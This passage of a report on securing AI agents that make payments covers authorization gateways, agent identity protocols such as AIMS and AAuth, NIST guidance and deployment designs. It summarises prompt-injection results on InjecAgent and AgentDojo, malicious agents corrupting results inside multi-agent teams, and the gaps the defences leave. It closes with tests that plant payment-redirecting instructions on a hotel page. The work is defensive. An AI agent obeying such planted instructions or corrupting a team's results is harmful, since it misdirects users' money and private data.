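5. The gateway can record it in the log.
6. It fits the task that the user declared at the start.

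Muruaga first applied the rules to InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools, and assumed that the agent would attempt every one. The rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But 308 of the 510 attacks meant to cause direct harm, or 60.4%, still succeeded, because each needed only one permitted action. The protection against theft depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. With one pair missing, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded.

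A second test used AgentDojo, which gives live agents tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the result wouldn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. The test covered 609 task-attack pairs.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
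| Sending data or money to an attacker | 75% to 100%, depending on the environment | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as changing a calendar or a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the gateway. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event, so the gateway couldn't distinguish the attack from the task. The other four used a combination missing from the list.

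The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, the agent's completion rate for user tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them all. In banking, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approvals, so the user lost about one in seven tasks that the agent would otherwise have finished.

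In the Lisbon booking, the hotel needs the guest's name and perhaps her passport number, so a strict rule against reading her documents and then contacting an outsider would block the booking. Muruaga allows an exception when the declared task clearly needs both actions. This permits the booking, but it also means the agent could leak private information from her documents, which the rule was meant to prevent.

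An attacker could also read the documents in one session and send them in another, because the gateway's memory covers only one session. The AgentDojo test inserted each attack at a fixed point, but a real attacker could spread it over many steps and learn from refusals. Muruaga invented and ran 23 kinds of attack that assumed full knowledge of the design, but an outside team would be a better judge.

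### Finding the agent responsible

A misled agent can cause harm without misusing a tool if it passes a false result to the next agent, which then acts on it as if it were true. Laws and colleagues measured this in teams of four agents. Each agent held information the others lacked, solved part of a problem and handed on the rest. The researchers made one randomly chosen agent malicious and tried 13 attacks, with 20 problems and five runs of each.

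In teams using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a malicious agent that received the task could always spoil the answer by replying falsely to the user or rewriting the task. Corrupting an intermediate result worked 46% of the time. Other attacks made the models read up to 7.7 times as much text, or extracted up to 94% of the relevant past tasks from another agent's memory.

The researchers' defence requires agents to sign every message they send, including the hash of the previous message, the user's deadline and the list of agents allowed to take part. Each recipient checks the whole record. These checks caught four of the 13 attacks while the task was still running. All four altered the user's task or the record of completed work. The checks could narrow the blame only to two neighbouring agents, because an auditor can't tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the recipient is making a false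 accusation.

The other nine attacks broke no rule that software could check. A language model read the signed record after each of these attacks and named a culprit. It was right 97% of the time on average, and 83% of the time for attacks that corrupted intermediate results. The paper's 98% figure for all 13 attacks counts an answer as correct if the malicious agent is among the suspects.

These figures come from a prompt stating that exactly one agent was malicious and instructing the auditor to name one even if none stood out. The auditor would therefore accuse an agent every time it checked the record of an honest team. An audit took about three seconds, so a payment company could run one before releasing a large sum, but the study gives no way to estimate how many honest payments this would delay. The study also assumed that malicious agents don't work together. The auditor's accuracy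 depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt adapted from earlier research, it fell from 96% to 64% on seven of the attacks.

### Limiting the damage

Narrow grants are still the easiest way to protect Maya, especially if they list the allowed hotels. If the payment agent looks up each hotel's account number in its own records, the planted instruction to use a different account has no effect.

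Limits have to cover everything the agent can do, including steps before the payment. AP2's security documentation calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on mandate limits to contain it. But as Louck and colleagues point out, the shopping agent looks up the customer's payment methods before any cart or mandate exists, so no mandate can limit that step. In their safeguard, the lookup service takes the customer's identity from the login session, so the agent has no way to name another customer and request their details.

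That safeguard works because it is outside the model. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is only text in the model's input, and Muruaga notes that other text can override it. A gateway or signing service doesn't read the hotel's web page, so text on the page can't influence it. But it does need a record of what Maya wanted. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), the session stores the user's exact words before the agent reads any outside source, and the agent can't change them later. This protects Maya's request from tampering, but someone or something still has to decide whether a $380 payment matches "somewhere quiet in Lisbon".

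Fresh approval returns that decision to Maya, provided the approval covers only one exact action. Muruaga's approvals work once, in one session, and contain a hash of the action's type, target and details. The first version of PCM accepted six lies about approval because the receiver checked only that some approval existed.

The studies measured the mechanism without involving a real person. Muruaga simulated the approvals, and Ghosh's benchmark used prepared answers. Maya might notice on the screen if the planted text led to an unfamiliar payee, but she would be much less likely to notice a fraudulent hotel with a plausible name and a reasonable price.

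### Harm within the limits

A false review can still steer the booking agent to the noisiest hotel on Maya's own list. Asking Maya to approve the booking may not help, because she has already allowed that hotel. Muruaga places this kind of harm outside the design, because the gateway can check whether an action is allowed but not whether it is the best choice.

Such losses are small for one traveller, but they add up. If a company's agents make 1,000 bookings under a $400 limit and manipulation adds $50 to each, the company loses $50,000 without any request being refused. Tighter signatures wouldn't reveal the loss. To detect it, the company would have to compare what its agents paid with prices available elsewhere, using a source the hotels don't control.

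## Choosing a design for a deployment

A builder who has to protect the $380 payment can choose from dozens of overlapping standards and drafts. Specialists disagree about whether these are enough or agents need a new protocol. The disagreement matters most when two agents meet for the first time, because companies that already know each other can fill many of the gaps with a contract.

### Assembling old parts or starting again

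AIMS, the Agent Identity Management System proposed by Kasselman and colleagues, treats an agent as a workload, meaning running software, so it can use the identifiers, certificates and OAuth tokens that companies already issue to software. AIMS arranges these in layers, with the identifier at the bottom, then credentials, authentication and authorization, and monitoring and policy above them. It defines no new protocol but sets some firm rules, including that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials.

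Lombardo, one of the six co-authors, argues in *Assembly Required* that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a shortage of standards. He accepts that agents are riskier than ordinary software. As evidence for the approach, he cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, which now let customers' software log in with workload identities instead of static keys. This is strong evidence for companies that have already set up trust, but weak evidence for strangers.

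Some supporters of the draft also criticized it. At a June meeting recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". He couldn't tell which tasks needed OAuth and which the WIMSE standards could handle alone. Paul Carleton asked for specific example deployments of delegation.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a new protocol instead. Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, and argues that its assumptions don't suit agents. Under OAuth, a developer normally registers a program with each server before the program uses it, but an agent discovers services as it works. A client identifier issued by Google isn't valid at GitHub. In AAuth, every agent has its own identifier and key and signs every request. Maya would also choose a "person server", which represents her, asks for her consent and records what her agents do. A service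 can sign a description of the access it requires, so an attacker can't substitute a different service while Maya is deciding.

Some of these objections apply less to OAuth's newer extensions. DPoP ties a token to a key, and another extension lets an agent use one web address as its identifier everywhere. Lombardo also lists a draft called OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, in which the service signs a request for approval of one operation. Hardt regards signing by the service as a change to OAuth's basic architecture, so this draft will test his argument. His case is stronger on simplicity, because AAuth settles choices that OAuth developers have to make by combining several documents correctly.

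The two sides also treat Maya's wish for "somewhere quiet" differently. AIMS does not cover how to translate a task into permissions. Hardt doubts that companies can agree on a shared vocabulary for such limits, so AAuth sends the task description and the agent's reasons to the person server, where Maya or an AI system acting for her decides. In *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, McGuinness writes that he had considered AAuth a better fresh start than OAuth but unclear about where lasting authority for a task would be held. He revised that criticism after Hardt added these task descriptions, called missions.

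*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), a separate proposal with the same name, extends OAuth for customer-support agents that people reach by phone or text message, where the agent can't show a login page. The agent asks for details such as a name, a birth date and the last four digits of a social security number. An authorization server issues a token only if the combination matches a customer. If the model gets the birth date wrong, the combination will probably match nobody. This guards against the model's mistakes, but someone who has stolen Maya's details would pass. The paper also doesn't specify the details of the token request.

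Supporters of decentralized identity want agents to earn trust without a central issuer. *Re*, astral100's reply to a NIST consultation, argues that an agent on an open network must be able to change providers and keep its identity. Trust would come from the agent's observed behaviour and from other network members vouching for it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents a specification in this area, KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), as an extension of the foundation's open standards.

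### A first meeting between strangers

Suppose the booking agent calls a payment company where it isn't registered. Under AIMS, the agent reads one file to find the company's authorization server and a second to find out how to log in there. The agent's identifier is the address of a file about itself, which the server downloads in place of a registration form. The agent can then send Maya to the server to log in and approve the payment. To proceed without her, it needs identity chaining, which requires the two companies' servers to trust each other already, and that trust can't be set up automatically.

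In Hardt's protocol, an agent registers with a service by making its first signed call. The payment company checks the signature using keys that the agent's provider publishes, and may serve the request on that basis alone. If it needs to know more, it returns an error and asks for a token from Maya's person server. Any person server can vouch for someone to any service without prior arrangement. That makes contact easy, but an attacker can also run a person server and claim to represent Maya. The payment company therefore has to know which person server to trust for her account, perhaps because she named one when she opened it.

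With Rosenberg and White's extension, the business runs the agent, so the unknown party is the person on the phone. With decentralized identity, the booking agent presents a credential, and the payment company decides whether to trust the issuer. If the company recognises no issuer, it can only tell whether the same key is used again.

All of these designs rely on some existing trust, and no published trial seems to compare them. A fair trial would send the same agent to, say, 50 services run by companies that had never dealt with it. It would count the bookings completed without staff changing a setting, the forged permissions accepted, and the facts each company learned about Maya. If OAuth with its extensions did as well as AAuth, few companies would have reason to support a second protocol. If calls kept failing because each company had combined the extensions differently, that would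 support Hardt's argument. The case for decentralized identity would be stronger if many services accepted credentials from several unrelated issuers.

Publicity is a poor substitute for such evidence. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared software downloads and development activity on 19 November and found that the most publicised specifications were often not the most used. Edwards found no clear winner in identity and delegation, a field in which he runs two companies. Web Bot Auth had the most downloads, but it identifies only the agent that makes a request, not the person behind it or what that person allowed.

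### Formal status

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| AIMS | Adopted by the IETF's WIMSE working group, as Kasselman and colleagues' document record showed on 9 September 2026 |
| Hardt's AAuth | Individual draft, version 11 of 25 September 2026, valid until 29 March 2027 |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | Individual draft, expired on 22 April 2026, according to Rosenberg and White's document record |
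| KYA-OS | Specification hosted by the Decentralized Identity Foundation, outside the IETF |

When an IETF working group adopts a draft, it takes the draft over and may change it, but adoption doesn't mean that the IETF has approved the contents. Hardt's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, but *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that it is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

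### NIST's advice

NIST takes a position close to AIMS for agents inside companies. It opened a consultation in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) and received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

Fisher and Galluzzo drew on those comments in NIST's 27 August post, *Back to the Future*. They advise companies to build on OAuth, SPIFFE and related standards, and to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. They warn against giving agents people's passwords, long-lived keys or broad permissions, and against relying too much on human approval.

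They are less confident about consumer services, which don't control the agents that use them and may not be able to tell an agent from a person. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that NIST's project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may cover them. NIST's advice therefore supports AIMS between companies that know each other, but doesn't settle what to use between parties that don't. In a comment on the post, someone from Hushmesh, a company that works on such systems, objected that existing standards leave too much unverified. Whoever accepts an agent also relies on its operator's staff, machines and key management, and these dependencies accumulate as agents call one another.

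*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Clancy, 2026), published on 27 October, is the follow-up on principles of durable design promised in the August post. Galluzzo's talk on the project's next steps was scheduled for 10 November, and NIST plans an online resource hub and formal publications. Builders can use the blog posts as advice but can't certify a product against them.

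### Choices for three deployments

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each case.

| | Agents inside one company | Two firms under contract | Unknown agent at a public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A workload identity for each instance | A workload identity under a domain named in the contract | A key published under the caller's web domain |
| Call signature | Mutual TLS, plus a signed body for payments | HTTP signature that covers the body | None for reading, HTTP signature that covers the body for changes |
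| Delegation | Token exchange, then transaction tokens | Identity chaining, plus the customer's signed grant for payments | The customer's own approval at the service |
| Lifetime | One hour for certificates, five minutes for tokens | 60 seconds for grants between servers, five minutes for access tokens | Five minutes and one action |
| Record | A company log that the agents can't edit | Receipts signed by both firms | The service's log, and a receipt for the customer |

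#### Agents inside one company

When the payment agent calls its own company's fraud checker and ledger, one organisation controls every machine and can decide which software to trust. AIMS fits this case well because the company can check each instance before issuing it a certificate and can shut down a faulty one by itself.

Mutual TLS is enough for most internal calls, and Hardt also considers it the right choice there. A payment that passes through a gateway or a queue needs a signed body as well.

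A central authorization server is better here than an offline chain of grants, because the company already depends on such a server and needs its running totals and quick cancellation. Tokens that expire after five minutes are short-lived enough for ordinary calls, but the ledger should check the token's status before each payment.

If an employee has to approve a large refund, the approval should come from the authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues don't count a click in the agent's own window as authorization, because nothing ties that click to a grant that other services can check. The company should also keep agents on employees' laptops out of the employees' own accounts. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend running such agents in a restricted environment such as a container.

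For the log, AIMS requires at least these details:

- the agent and the user it acts for
- the service, the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier for the transaction
- any evidence about the agent's condition that affected the decision
- later cancellations and their causes

The company should add the grant's identifier and a hash of the request. Without them, an investigator might know that an agent paid a hotel but not which approval it relied on.

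#### Two firms under contract

The booking company and the payment company can exchange the addresses of their public keys when they sign the contract. They can also agree on what `hotel.pay` means and how to refer to Maya, which removes much of Hardt's objection about vocabulary. For access that involves no customer, such as downloading a monthly statement, the Workload Authorization Grant from Anthropic and others would let new booking agents connect without further setup.

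Calls between the firms will probably pass through a gateway at each end, so each payment request needs a signature over the body. If the firms choose Hardt's protocol, AAuth, the payment company has to ask for this explicitly, because AAuth signatures must cover the method, host, path and key, but each service decides whether they must also cover the body.

Identity chaining is the most practical form of delegation here, because both firms can use it with their existing servers. For payments, the payment company should also require a grant signed by Maya, so it doesn't have to take the booking company's word that she consented. The firms could drop that requirement for small sums if their contract makes the booking company cover disputed payments.

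The contract also has to cover stolen keys. Suppose it limits the booking company to $20,000 of payments an hour and allows two hours to report a theft. If the payment company relies only on the booking company's word, a thief with the keys to the booking company's server could order $40,000 of payments before the reporting deadline. If each payment also needs a customer's grant, the thief can use only grants that already exist.

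Both firms should sign a receipt for each payment and keep a copy until the deadline for disputes has passed. For large sums, they can also register a hash with an independent log.

#### An unknown agent at a public service

A hotel with a public booking site doesn't need the same evidence for every request from an agent it has never encountered. Hardt's protocol lets a service set different requirements for different addresses on its site, and the hotel can do this with any of the designs.

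| Request | What the hotel should require |
|---|---|
| Read prices | No signature, but a limit on the number of requests |
| Hold a room for 15 minutes | A signed request and a limit on holds |
| Pay for a new booking | A signed request and a payment that the hotel's payment company accepts |
| Read or change Maya's reservation | A signed request, plus Maya's login and approval for that reservation |

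A key published under a web domain lets the hotel recognise a returning caller but doesn't show that the caller is honest. Suppose the hotel has 40 rooms and allows one hold per domain. An attacker could buy 40 domains for about $10 each and block the whole hotel for $400. On busy dates, the hotel should therefore ask for a small deposit.

For a new booking, the hotel mainly needs to know that it will be paid. It can let the payment company check Maya's authority, since that company has a relationship with her. Her existing reservation is different because it contains private details and a stranger's agent can claim to represent her. The agent should send Maya to the hotel's own login page, where she approves one change to one reservation. The resulting token should work only with that agent's key and expire after five minutes.

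The hotel should keep a record of the key, the request and the approval, and send Maya a receipt using contact details it already has. If the agent supplied a new email address during the same visit, a receipt sent there might reach only the attacker. The hotel can soon delete its records of callers that only read prices.

### Callers without a signature

A missing signature is not evidence of an attack, since most people's browsers and many honest agents don't sign requests. A public service can let unsigned callers read public pages. If they request anything that needs a signature, the service should make no changes and return a 401 error with a header specifying the kind of signature required.

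The service shouldn't offer a weaker alternative to a signature in the same error reply. Hardt's protocol allows one error reply to list both a bearer token and a signature as ways to log in. This is useful while companies upgrade their software, but a payment address should accept only the signature, so that a stolen token is useless there.

If a caller normally signs its requests, an unsigned request in its name deserves more suspicion. Somebody may have removed the signature in transit, or an update may have broken the caller's software. The service should refuse the request, keep requiring signatures and alert the caller's company through a known contact.

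### Agents in a person's browser

Maya might instead let an agent operate a browser where she is already logged in to the hotel's site. With every request, the browser sends her session cookie, a small piece of data that shows the site she has logged in. To the hotel, the request appears to come from Maya whether she or the agent clicked the button.

The hotel should ask for fresh approval on a second device, such as Maya's phone, before a payment, a change of email address or a download of personal records. For a payment, the phone should show the payee and the amount, because an agent that controls the browser could alter what the page displays. Reading a reservation needs no approval beyond the existing session. Trying to detect the agent from its typing speed or mouse movements instead would be unreliable, and might also block people who use screen readers or other assistive software.

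If the agent identifies itself, the hotel can offer it a separate token with fewer permissions. Getting this token should take no more effort than sharing the session, because Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing credentials until the secure option is also the easy one. For actions taken in an ordinary session, the hotel's log should record that the request came through Maya's session, not that Maya personally made it.

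### Who decides which agents may use the web

Signature requirements could give a few large companies control over whose agents can use the web. A small hotel is unlikely to write its own rules, so it buys protection from a network company and may leave the default settings unchanged. If those settings admit only agents on the network company's list, an assistant that Maya runs on her own computer could lose access to thousands of sites at once. A company that runs such a list and makes an agent would have a reason to favour its own.

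One reply is that signing doesn't require anyone's permission. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the Web Bot Auth group's task as authentication. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and each site can decide what to do with the signature. Sites already block visitors based on network address and behaviour, which often favours well-known companies, whereas a signature gives a small operator a way to build a reputation. A hotel also has a legitimate interest in refusing automated traffic that costs it money.

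These replies answer the objection to signatures better than the objection to lists. A new key has no reputation, and an attacker can create thousands, so sites will want somebody to tell them which keys to trust. Decentralized credentials would let several organisations do this, but if most sites accepted the same two issuers, those issuers would have the same power. Requiring a domain also makes it easier to identify a person who runs her own agent.

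The best protection is to let unsigned callers read and to base stricter requirements on the action rather than the agent's brand. A company that runs a list should publish its criteria, explain refusals and let operators appeal. Sites should be able to add an agent that the list omits. A low-risk request shouldn't need anyone's approval in advance, although a payment may still need a trusted payment company.

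### Tests for a reviewer

A reviewer can run these tests on a copy of the system that can't move real money.

1. Remove the signature from a valid payment request. The service should refuse it, even if the request also contains a valid bearer token.
2. Change $380 to $880 in the body and leave the signature alone. The service should refuse the request.
3. Send one signed request to every server, then restart them and send it again. The hotel should be paid only once.
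4. Raise the limit in a delegated grant above the limit in its parent, then restore it and delete the city. The service should refuse both versions.
5. Attach another customer's genuine grant to Maya's request. The service should refuse it.
6. Cancel Maya's permission and keep sending new payment requests with fresh signatures. The last one accepted should fall within the delay that the operator promised.
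7. Put an instruction on a test hotel's page to pay a different account. Even if the agent signs the request, the payment should fail.
8. Try to pay using only a copied session cookie. Maya's phone should show the correct payee and amount, and no payment should go through without her approval.
9. Visit the public site with a new agent on a new domain. It should be able to read prices without applying to anyone.
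10. Give the records of one disputed payment to someone who didn't build the system. That person should be able to find who approved it, which agents handled it and when any cancellation arrived.
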